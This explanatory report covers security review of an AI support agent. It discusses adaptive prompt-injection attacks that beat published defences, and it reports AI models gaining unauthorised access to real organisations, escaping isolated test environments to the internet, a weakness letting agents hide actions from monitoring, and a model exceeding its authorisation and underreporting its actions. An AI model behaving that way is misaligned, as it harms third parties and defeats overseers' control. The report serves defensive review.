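The researchers detected no leaks in 15,000 attempts against a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, though some of those attempts also faced other defences. This probably overstates the filter's protection, because both the filter and the scoring program looked for exact wording and could have missed a secret that came out in a disguised form. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. The defences that had failed did better when combined, even without the filter. Only 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked anything, and none of those leaks was serious.

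The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. For each defence, they chose the type of attack most likely to beat it, gave the attacker plenty of computing power, and checked successful attacks by hand. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences, but rose above 90% for most of them when attackers adapted.

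| Type of defence | Attack success rate against fixed attacks | Against attackers who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | As low as 1% for two defences | Above 95% for both |
| Training the model to resist injection | 2% for one defence | 96% |
| Filters that look for attacks | Not given for the four filters in the main text | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Near zero for most of the 12 defences | For one defence, 76% without knowledge of the check and 95% with it |

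Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A company that runs only automated tests may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately ignored the resources an attacker would need. Their automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas someone emailing the shop sees only the reply, and the shop can block a sender after a few suspicious messages. The 90% figures therefore don't predict how often attacks on the support agent would succeed, but they are a good reason to distrust a near-zero success rate from a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that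 the defense is broken".

Controls outside the model may resist attacks better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Across three simulated applications, standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent and adaptive ones 2.6%. Without Progent, the success rate was as high as 58% in one application. The test was small, with three runs per condition, and it used only one handwritten adaptive attack, so a better attacker might have succeeded more often.

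*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used a group of cooperating agents to search for injections and found that current models are still vulnerable to them. It also reports that the only reproducible open-source tool for adaptive attacks had a very low success rate even against older models. If a company runs that tool and finds nothing, the reason may be the tool's weakness rather than the product's security.

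The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by testing what happens after an attack on the model has succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise companies to assume that a model given untrusted input could produce any output. A tester can replace the model in the test copy with a short program that requests every refund and order the tester can think of, and record what gets through. If the payment service never pays more than €1,000 a day in this test, its cap doesn't depend on how persuasive the next email is. The test will find a gap only if one of the program's requests exposes it, but the tester can list amounts, cards and order numbers far more completely than ways of phrasing an email.

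Tests of the model itself are still useful, because they show how often the limits outside the model will have to stop an attack. The test record should include the attack success rate, how many separate campaigns the tester ran, how long each lasted, what feedback the attacker received and whether the attacker knew about the defences.

### From a finding to a repair

Each finding needs a severity, a deadline, someone to fix it and a retest. Microsoft's risk assessment for AI systems bases severity on the data a model handles and how much the business depends on the model. Its suggested levels include sensitive personal data under both "critical" and "high", so the reviewer still has to judge how many people a flaw could affect. Four findings for the support agent might look like this.

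| Finding | Severity | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gets the agent to reveal another customer's address | Critical | Before launch | Repeat the attack, then request the order directly with the agent's credentials |
| Simultaneous requests exceed the daily cap | High | Before the agent can pay refunds | Send 50 requests at once, then 500 |
| The library that opens photos has a known flaw | High | Before the agent accepts photos | Scan again and confirm the new version is live |
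| The agent will end its replies with a rhyme about herring | Low | The next version, if at all | Add the email to the automated suite |

Three of the deadlines depend on a feature going live rather than on a calendar date. This lets the shop launch on time with fewer features and gives the developer a reason to finish the repair.

A retest of a model needs more than one attempt. If an attack used to work one time in five and nothing has been fixed, a single retry will still fail 80% of the time, but fourteen retries in a row will all fail only about 4% of the time. The tester should also try variations, in case the developer has blocked only the original wording, and send some honest emails to check that the agent still helps customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness.

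The available figures suggest that companies leave most of the serious flaws found in their AI products unfixed. These figures come from the security testing firm Cobalt, which has an interest in making the problem look urgent. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, released in April 2026, reports that organisations had fixed 38% of high-risk findings in language-model products, the lowest share for any type of application it tests. Cobalt rated 32% of its AI findings high risk, compared with 12% of all findings.

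BetaNews' *Organizations fix under half of exploitable vulnerabilities* (2025), citing Cobalt's previous edition, reported that the repair rate for serious flaws in generative AI applications was 21% a year earlier. The rate for serious findings of all kinds was about 69%. The rise from 21% to 38% may reflect real progress or a different mix of customers and products.

Part of the gap probably exists because a developer can replace an outdated library in an afternoon but can't make another company's model immune to prompt injection. A finding written as "the model follows instructions in emails" may therefore stay open for years. If the tester instead writes that "an email can trigger a refund to a new card", the developer can close the finding with a rule in the payment service.

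Managers may not know how many findings are still open. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), produced with Cobalt, draws on more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations and on a survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners. In the survey, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners. Whoever signs off the support agent should therefore check the retest results rather than rely on a manager's summary.

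Cobalt also measures the half-life of high-risk findings, the time an organisation takes to fix half of them. The Cobalt release reports 10 days for what it calls elite teams and 249 days for others. The measure is more useful for a whole company than for a single launch. Even with a half-life of 10 days, a team that gets its test report a week before release will probably ship with more than half of the high-risk findings unfixed.

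### The test environment needs a review too

In 2026, several tests of frontier models' hacking skills reached real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the environment, had left them connected. Neither company noticed at the time, and nor did the two victims that Anthropic had reached. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs.

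These were dangerous-capability evaluations, not product tests, but the cause was an ordinary configuration mistake that the first test in the table above should catch. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a more worrying case: its models had exploited an unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated environment. An environment for testing very capable models has to withstand escape attempts by the models as well as mistakes by its operators.

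Reading a sample of the logs would have been a poor safeguard. With six bad runs among 141,006, a reviewer who read 300 at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of seeing one. Irregular adds that the problem usually appeared late in a run, often after hundreds of steps, and that automated monitoring works poorly because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design. Checking before the run whether the test machine can reach the internet takes a minute and gives a definite answer.

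Irregular has described the cases at its clients as a single issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about it in late July, but that the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). A contract for outside testing should settle in advance who reports an incident, to whom and how quickly. It should also state who is responsible for closing the network connection, since both sides had apparently misunderstood whose job that was.

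The shop's own tests could do damage on a smaller scale. If an attack succeeds on a test copy that still holds the live payment credentials, the copy will pay out real money. Before each round of tests, someone should confirm that the copy uses a dummy payment service and invented orders, and that it can't connect to anything outside the test network except the model vendor.

The invented details also need checking. One of Irregular's scenarios used a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain, and some of the models targeted that domain. Irregular now wants to recheck such names before every run, because someone could have registered a matching domain since the last one. The shop's invented customers also have email addresses, so the tester should use only addresses the shop controls to avoid sending test replies to strangers.

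## Recording the controls and checking that they run

After the tests, the reviewer knows which refunds the payment service refuses, what happened when 50 requests arrived at once and what the developer changed afterwards. The software firm loses most of that knowledge when the reviewer moves to another product, unless somebody records it in a form another person can check. The law requires some companies to keep documents, but those documents can meet the legal requirement without showing the next reviewer whether the refund limit works.

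### What a control record holds

A control record describes one control in six short entries. The table shows these entries for the support agent's refund limit, next to the kind of sentence common in security policies.

| Entry | Record for the refund limit | "Appropriate safeguards are in place against improper refunds" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's account can't pay out more than €200 per refund without staff approval, or more than €1,000 in any 24 hours | Readers decide for themselves what "appropriate" and "improper" mean |
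| Where it is enforced | A rule in the payment service that applies to the agent's account | Perhaps the payment service, perhaps the system prompt or a staff handbook |
| Owner | M. Keller, payments lead | Nobody |
| Evidence | Payment logs from two tests on a copy with the live settings, with 50 and then 500 simultaneous requests. Each test paid out €1,000. On the live service, a request for €201 waited for approval | None |
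| Last test | 4 December 2026 | None |
| Changes that void it | A new version of the payment service, a change to either limit, or another way for the agent to give out money, such as store credit | None, since no change could make the sentence false |

Even if the agent paid out €50,000 over a weekend, the shop could still say that its safeguards had been appropriate. But the claim in the record would be false as soon as the agent paid a sixth €200 refund within 24 hours.

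A reviewer can sometimes reject a record on the second entry alone. If it lists the prompt as the only place where the control is enforced, the reviewer can tell that the control is weak without testing it. OpenAI disclosed two unapproved actions by its agents, both involving internet use that the prompt forbade, according to The News' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents*.

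The control's owner should be someone who can repair it. The shop's head of customer service is responsible for wrongful refunds but can't change the payment service, so the payments lead is listed in the record as the owner. The evidence should be the actual requests and payment log, because the test can't be rerun from a summary.

The last entry is the hardest to write and probably the most useful. Whoever updates the payment service may not know about the support agent, and won't check its control records first. The developer can address this by adding the test with 50 simultaneous requests to the payment service's own automated tests. An update that breaks the cap will then fail the test before it goes live.

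### Checking a record against the live product

Checking every record takes time, so a reviewer might check a sample. Suppose the software firm has 60 control records across its products and 6 of them are wrong. If the reviewer checks 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is about 68%, and with 20 it is about 92%. But if only one record is wrong, a reviewer who checks 10 has just a one in six chance of finding it. The reviewer should therefore check the records for controls over money and customers' data every time, and sample the rest.

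For each record, the reviewer first reads the limit from the payment service's live configuration, since the code and the design document show only what somebody intended. The reviewer also needs to confirm that the rule actually blocks requests. Security filters and payment rules often have a monitoring mode, which logs forbidden requests but lets them through, for teams to use while they adjust a new rule. If someone leaves a rule in this mode, the configuration still shows the right limit, but the rule doesn't enforce it.

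The next step is to attempt the forbidden action. On the live service, the reviewer can use an order that the shop placed with its own card, so that the money returns to the shop if the limit fails. The reviewer should request a refund of €201 and also send the same request for €200. If the service pays €200 and holds €201, it held the refund because of the amount. The €201 request isn't enough evidence on its own, because the payment service also checks whether the carrier has marked the parcel as lost and may have held the refund for that reason, or because the reviewer's credentials had expired.

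The reviewer then repeats the check whenever one of the listed changes occurs. Outside tools need a further comparison because their suppliers can change them without notice. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its scanner fetches a server's list of tools, fetches it again after 30 seconds or after using one of them, and flags any tool whose name or input format has changed unannounced. A company could save the list on the day of the sign-off and compare it with the server's current list every night. The saved list should include each tool's description as well as its name and input format.

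### How records go out of date

Security staff call it "drift" when a live system gradually departs from its records. Each step usually has a sensible reason. The shop raises the refund limit to €500 for the week after Christmas, and nobody lowers it again. An engineer gives the agent's account wider access to investigate a fault, then goes on holiday without removing it. Because neither change involves a release, neither goes to the reviewer.

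An agent that runs on an employee's credentials may keep its access after the employee changes jobs. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* reports that Nudge Security, a vendor that monitors which AI tools its customers' employees use, often found agents set up this way. Among customers that had any agents, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. Nudge's customers may not be typical, but the same problem can arise wherever agents run on employees' credentials. If an agent has no account of its own, a control record that lists "the agent's account" as the place of enforcement is wrong from the start.

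*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a larger population for a year. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, and it has no built-in password check. When installed directly, it accepts connections only from the same machine. When run with the standard command for a container (a package holding a program and everything it needs), it accepts connections from any network that can reach it. A team could test the direct installation, record that outsiders can't connect, and then put the container version into use.

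In daily scans of all IPv4 internet addresses from February 2025 to February 2026, the number of addresses where anyone could reach Ollama rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. For each of five known vulnerabilities, between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses with an outdated version later upgraded it. Newer versions became more common mostly because new addresses replaced old ones.

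Those percentages may overstate the owners' negligence. Half of the addresses answered on five days or fewer, which left little time for an upgrade, and an upgraded server that moved to a new address would count as a disappearance. But about a tenth of the addresses answered on at least 90 days. If most of their owners had kept the software up to date, the upgrade rates would probably have been well above 3%.

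### What developers publish

A shop that buys the support agent as an online service can't inspect the developer's configuration and depends on what the developer discloses. *The AI Agent Index*, a public database from researchers at several universities, tracks how much developers disclose about well-known agents. Its first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers gave ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety.

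*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the latest edition, describes 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. To be included, a product had to be widely used, general-purpose and able to take at least three actions in a row without help. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13, the group closest to the support agent, were platforms on which businesses build agents.

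Seven of the researchers filled in 45 entries for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each covered a subject, such as safety, for all the agents, and at least one colleague checked each entry. They worked from public documents, demonstrations and letters from the developers, and did not test the agents. Every developer had four weeks to correct its entries, but only four developers made substantive comments.

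| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as its model | 4 |
| A programme for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Documented isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
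| No documented protections against harmful actions | 9 |
| No documented compliance standards | 5 |

The three agents with documented outside testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four other agents belong to neither this group nor the group of 23. The entries also cover safety in general, so a test of whether an agent helps with dangerous chemistry would count, even though it doesn't show whether a stranger can make the agent pay a refund.

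The researchers wrote "None found" where they had found no public information and "None" only where they had confirmed absence. The distinction matters to a buyer because a developer may keep thorough internal tests private, or show a penetration test report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Staufer and colleagues accept that they may have missed such work. The count of 25 reflects what an outsider can check, so a buyer who wants to know more has to ask the developer.

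HubSpot's platform for business agents is an intermediate case. The company states that a testing firm, PacketLabs, did a penetration test, but the researchers found neither the method nor the results. A buyer can't tell from this whether the test covered the agents or only the login page.

Some of what developers publish describes a different product from the one the buyer will run. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes the complaint that many developers document the underlying language model but disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it. The deployed product can also differ from the vendor's default settings, so the report behind Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) advises buyers to score each platform twice, keep compliance certificates separate from technical defences,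 and repeat the audit every quarter.

Disclosure is also limited after something has gone wrong. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that 24% fully explained the cause and 12% gave the exact model and version. Half took 70 days or more to appear. If a deployer's control record becomes void when someone publishes an attack on the same model, the deployer will often be unable to tell whether that has happened.

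### Why people accept safety claims

Buyers and governments accept many safety claims on this evidence. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025), security studies researchers at Charles University in Prague, try to explain why. Their argument is partly technical and partly political.

To make a model safe, developers train it on people's preferences between alternative answers, have red teams look for failures, and then train it again on what the red teams found. The people who supply the preferences are inconsistent and can't cover every case, and the system that learns from them may generalise wrongly. Testing can't find all the resulting failures. Spelda and Stritecky draw a comparison with ordinary software, where even a simple program has more possible routes through its code than anyone could test. A claim about the program's overall reliability therefore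 rests on an assumption about the untested routes, and a claim about a model's reliability rests on a similar assumption about its untested answers.

In the political half of the paper, Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies fill this gap with red teaming itself. By announcing and carrying it out, a company shows that it is managing the risk, and the public comes to see the product as safe more because of the activity than because of its results. The idea comes from research on migration and terrorism, where officials base claims about security on routine risk management. Spelda and Stritecky cite President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, as evidence that this worked for AI, because it gave red teaming an official role. They read the order as accepting preference training and red teaming as sufficient for safety.

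The technical half of Spelda and Stritecky's argument is well supported for models, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks are good evidence for it. But it doesn't extend to every control. The payment service can also receive more sequences of requests than anyone could test, yet a competent engineer can read the few lines of code that compare the day's total with €1,000 and work out what they do in every case. Spelda and Stritecky discuss only the behaviour of models, not limits outside them. Their argument refutes the claim that nobody can fool the support agent, but not the claim about its daily cap.

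The political half has less evidence to support it. Company announcements and an executive order show what companies and officials said, but not what persuaded them. Officials can order red teaming to find harmful capabilities without treating a clean result as proof of safety.

The counts in the AI Agent Index allow a rough test. If a practice persuades people more than its results do, we would expect developers to publicise their frameworks and certificates more readily than their results. Consistent with this, Staufer and colleagues found that 25 of the 30 agents had at least one documented compliance standard, while 5 had published results from internal safety tests. But corporate buyers also ask for certificates, and detailed results could help an attacker, so the counts can't show which motives explain the pattern.

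Spelda and Stritecky want a wider range of people to take part in red teaming. This should reveal harms that a narrow group would overlook, but it wouldn't show that 50 simultaneous refunds exceed a cap. They also favour small models built for one task, because there is less to align and test. One of their examples is a LinkedIn model that matches candidates to jobs. If it reads what candidates write, a hidden instruction might still steer it, as in David C's example of the doctored CV. Spelda and Stritecky call single-task models "arguably" more manageable and report no attack on one.

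The argument is a good reason to keep each claim in a control record as narrow as its test. "In 30 campaigns of 10 emails each, nobody obtained another customer's address" is more useful than "We red-teamed the agent" because it gives the result of the effort and lets a reader see how much remains open.

### Evidence from running systems

Telemetry, data recorded from running systems, does not depend on what developers choose to publish. Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports that 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, meaning that the agent could be started by a request whose origin it could not verify. In some cases, anyone who knew the right web address could start the agent.

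The support agent could easily have this fault. Suppose the mail server starts the agent by sending a request to a web address each time an email arrives. If the agent's program doesn't check a signature on that request, an outsider who learns the address can submit a fake email under any sender's name. The fake email would bypass the mail server's filters, but the rules in the payment service would still apply.

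About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. Some probably run only for monthly or quarterly jobs. Around a quarter of the inactive agents could still be started from outside the company and still had their stored access. Tal Baron, who runs Arrakis, says unused agents stay in place because in most companies nobody owns them.

Arrakis found at least one exposure in 82% of agents, but it counts a missing check on outgoing data as an exposure. Seventy percent of agents connected to a service that Arrakis classes as sensitive, and Arrakis could not verify such a check in 99.4% of those. That is about 70% of all agents, so this one item may account for most of the 82%. A missing check on outgoing data is a weaker finding than an open trigger, and some of these agents may have checks that Arrakis couldn't see.

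Arrakis is a security vendor, and worrying figures help it sell. Its customers pay for this kind of security either because they are careful or because they already had a problem, so their agents could be better or worse than average. The percentages also count agents rather than companies, so one customer with a thousand abandoned automations could change them considerably. The article gives the sample size only as "thousands". The figures are good evidence that such faults exist in live systems at companies that care about security, but they don't show how common the faults are across all companies.

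ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that Salt Labs, the research arm of another vendor, found MCP-related systems in 22% of its customers' environments in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. These figures measure adoption rather than security, but each new connection is another thing to record.

### Scans from outside

Researchers without access to customers' systems can still scan the public internet. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues scanned MCP servers for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), and Padilla ran his own scans in July 2026. Both checked whether the servers used OAuth, a standard way of giving a program limited access to someone's account.

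| Study | How the servers were found | Live servers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines for internet-connected systems | 7,973 | 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth |
| Padilla | Eleven public sources, including software registries | 640, of which he tested 414 | 91.8% of those tested did not use OAuth |

Padilla's 91.8% includes many servers that used a fixed key or token, so it is not the share that required no credentials. In the one scan where he counted servers that required none, he found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. Zhou and colleagues' figure is 41%, but neither sample is random, so the difference may just reflect where each of them looked.

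Many of these servers are also not real products. Of the 464 that Padilla found in that scan, 193 were gone three days later. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the unprotected servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the 41% overstates how many companies are at risk. However, one of the servers held a company's customer records. The company had meant it for internal use and probably recorded the control as "internal access only", but anybody who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

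A login can also be in place without being effective. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total, some of which could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers had to leave out 316 other servers, which were behind strict company access controls and are likely to be better protected.

The company with the exposed customer records could have found its mistake by connecting to the server from outside its network without a password. The shop can do the same with the support agent's order lookup and have a program repeat the attempt every night.

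## Deciding whether to release

Once the nightly checks are running, the reviewer passes the support agent's file to the people who will decide whether to launch the agent. They need the main attack paths, the control record for each, the test results with the number of campaigns that produced them, every open finding, and an estimate of the residual risk in money or people affected. They couldn't tell what they are accepting from a one-line rating such as "medium risk".

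Frontier laboratories publish some of this evidence in a system card, a report released with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. It also includes evaluations by two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. The card has about two pages on prompt injection, compared with a 28-page chapter on how well people can monitor the model. Page counts are a crude measure of coverage, but a company that builds an agent on Astra would still need its own evidence about prompt injection through email.

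The decision has four possible outcomes:

- Release, if the residual risk is acceptable with the product as it stands.
- Release with limits, if it is acceptable with fewer features, fewer users or smaller permissions.
- Delay, if a particular repair or test could change the answer. The decision should name that repair or test, or nobody will know when to look at the product again.
- Cancel, if no repair would make the risk acceptable, or the repair would cost more than the product is worth.

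### Who has the last word

There is a good case for letting the business owner decide, who at the shop is the head of customer service. The owner knows what the agent saves and what a delay costs, and wrongful refunds come out of the owner's budget. Reviewers get blamed when an attack succeeds but get little credit when a launch goes well, so a reviewer with a veto may refuse too often. That would give product teams another reason to avoid the review.

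The business owner has the opposite problem, because they may already have promised the managing director a launch date. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the shop. The head of customer service can accept a €5,000 loss on the shop's behalf, because the shop will pay it. But if the agent gives a customer's address to a stranger, the harm falls on the customer, who had no say in the decision.

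It therefore makes sense to divide the decision by who would be harmed. The business owner could accept risks to the company's own money, while the reviewer could block any launch with an open critical finding about customers' data. Disputes could go to an executive, as they did at Microsoft, and an executive who overrules the reviewer should personally sign to accept the risk.

It helps to write down the grounds for blocking a release long before anyone wants to block one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does this for dangerous capabilities by requiring stronger safeguards before release if a model reaches a certain level. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to trigger the toughest of these requirements, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. The rules evidently have some force, but OpenAI wrote them, measures its own models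 against them and decides when the safeguards are good enough.

### The decision on the support agent

The developer has fixed the most serious flaw found in the review. The tester ran 30 campaigns of 10 emails each and did not obtain anyone else's address, and the order database rejected a direct request for a stranger's order. The daily cap still worked when 500 requests were sent at once. The library that opens photos still has its known flaw.

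The shop should release the agent with limits. It can go live on 14 December with order lookups and refunds, but can't open photos until the developer has updated the library.

The head of customer service asks to raise the agent's refund cap from €1,000 to €5,000 a day until mid-January. Under the current cap, the agent can pay five refunds of €200 a day before honest customers have to wait for staff, and the shop expects many more lost parcels around Christmas. Raising the cap requires an exception, which is a recorded permission to depart from a requirement for a limited time.

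| Entry | Exception for the daily cap |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The agent pays out no more than €1,000 in any 24 hours |
| What applies instead | No more than €5,000 in any 24 hours, with an alert to an employee on call at €2,500 |
| Reason | More lost parcels over Christmas |
| Owner | The head of customer service, whose budget bears the loss |
| Expiry | 15 January 2027, when the payment service restores the lower cap by itself |
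| Fallback | The payment service refuses all the agent's refunds, and staff handle them |

Without the expiry date, the higher cap would probably still be in force in June. The shop should test the fallback before launch to make sure refunds reach the staff queue. Changing the cap also voids its control record, so the tester has to repeat the test with simultaneous requests. Fifty requests for €200 each total €10,000, and the payment service should pay exactly €5,000.

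The cap limits direct refund losses to €5,000 a day, whatever the attack success rate. At €200 per refund, an attacker needs about 2,500 hostile emails to reach the cap if one in 100 works, or about 28 if nine in ten work. In both cases the payment service refuses the next refund, so the shop doesn't need to know which rate is right.

The total loss depends on how many days pass before somebody stops the attack. If an employee reads the refund log on the morning of Thursday 24 December and nobody looks again until Monday 28 December, the shop could lose about €20,000. The alert should keep the loss to €5,000 if the employee on call stops the agent within a day. An attack can continue after an alert. When one of OpenAI's research models got onto the internet in September, monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's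 *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The refund cap doesn't prevent several other harms. The agent can still leak customers' addresses, though the order database could keep such a leak small by limiting how many customers' records the agent opens in an hour. The agent could also insult customers, promise them things the shop doesn't offer, or give out store credit through a service that the cap doesn't cover. The cap also creates a new problem, because an attacker can use it up every morning and leave honest customers waiting for their refunds.

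The head of customer service can sign for the possible €20,000. The reviewer has no grounds for a veto because no critical finding about customers' data is open.

### Faster reviews in 2025

Laboratories make the same kind of decision under more pressure, and in 2025 they were criticised for making it too quickly. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of new models from months to days. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. The shortened tests mainly covered dangerous capabilities and model behaviour.

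In May 2025, NPR reported that internal documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and social risk reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated cases. These reviews covered harm to users more than attacks on the product. The plan resembles the software firm's intake form and has the same weakness.

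### OpenAI's Astra models

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

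OpenAI chose to release Astra with limits. Most customers would get the model, but only a small group of testers would get its full hacking ability, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026). OpenAI set the limits because of a dangerous capability, not because of a flaw in the product's security or bad behaviour by the model, although the limits are themselves security controls. The Straits Times reports that Amelia Glaese, who oversees safety work at OpenAI, acknowledged that the limits would sometimes interrupt legitimate work and said the company would try to minimise this.

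The evidence about Astra's behaviour was mixed. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both findings can be correct because the tests set different tasks, but anyone who saw only one would have had the wrong idea of the model.

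News came out on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). These reasons concern the model's behaviour, although Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributed the decision to security. The behaviour does affect security, since an agent that uses outside services without asking could leak data with no attacker involved.

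Part of the trouble came from an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new version was less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still respect its limits. OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep refining the underlying model. The support agent could show the same trade-off. If the payment service refuses a refund, the shop wants the agent to tell the customer, but a more persistent model might look for another way to issue it.

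OpenAI released another Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity, and both went to ordinary paying subscribers, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Those measures could limit misuse, but they aren't evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra stays within its instructions better than the cancelled model.

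OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September, because of concerns about both security and model behaviour. A configuration error had left a gap in an environment that should have been offline, and a research model had used it to reach the internet. Before restarting on 1 October, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that they succeeded and reached the live internet. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that such research settings differ from those in which customers use its products, so the pause is weak evidence about the security of ChatGPT.

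OpenAI supplied most of the evidence for restarting training. Earlier in the year, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

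### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. They concern different things, though some reports treated them as one.

| What Anthropic delayed | Until when | Reason it gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of its next model | January instead of November, or later | To protect the weights better and improve alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and people's intentions | Both security and behaviour |
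| General release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers improve | The filters that detect misuse were not good enough | Product security |
| Full internal use of one model | No date given | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Probably both |

The hold on general release is the closest to an ordinary security review, because Anthropic tested a control, found it too weak and held back the products that depended on it. Amodei called the delays to release and internal use "costly" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), the training delay was not a response to any particular incident. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is using the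 time to move well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

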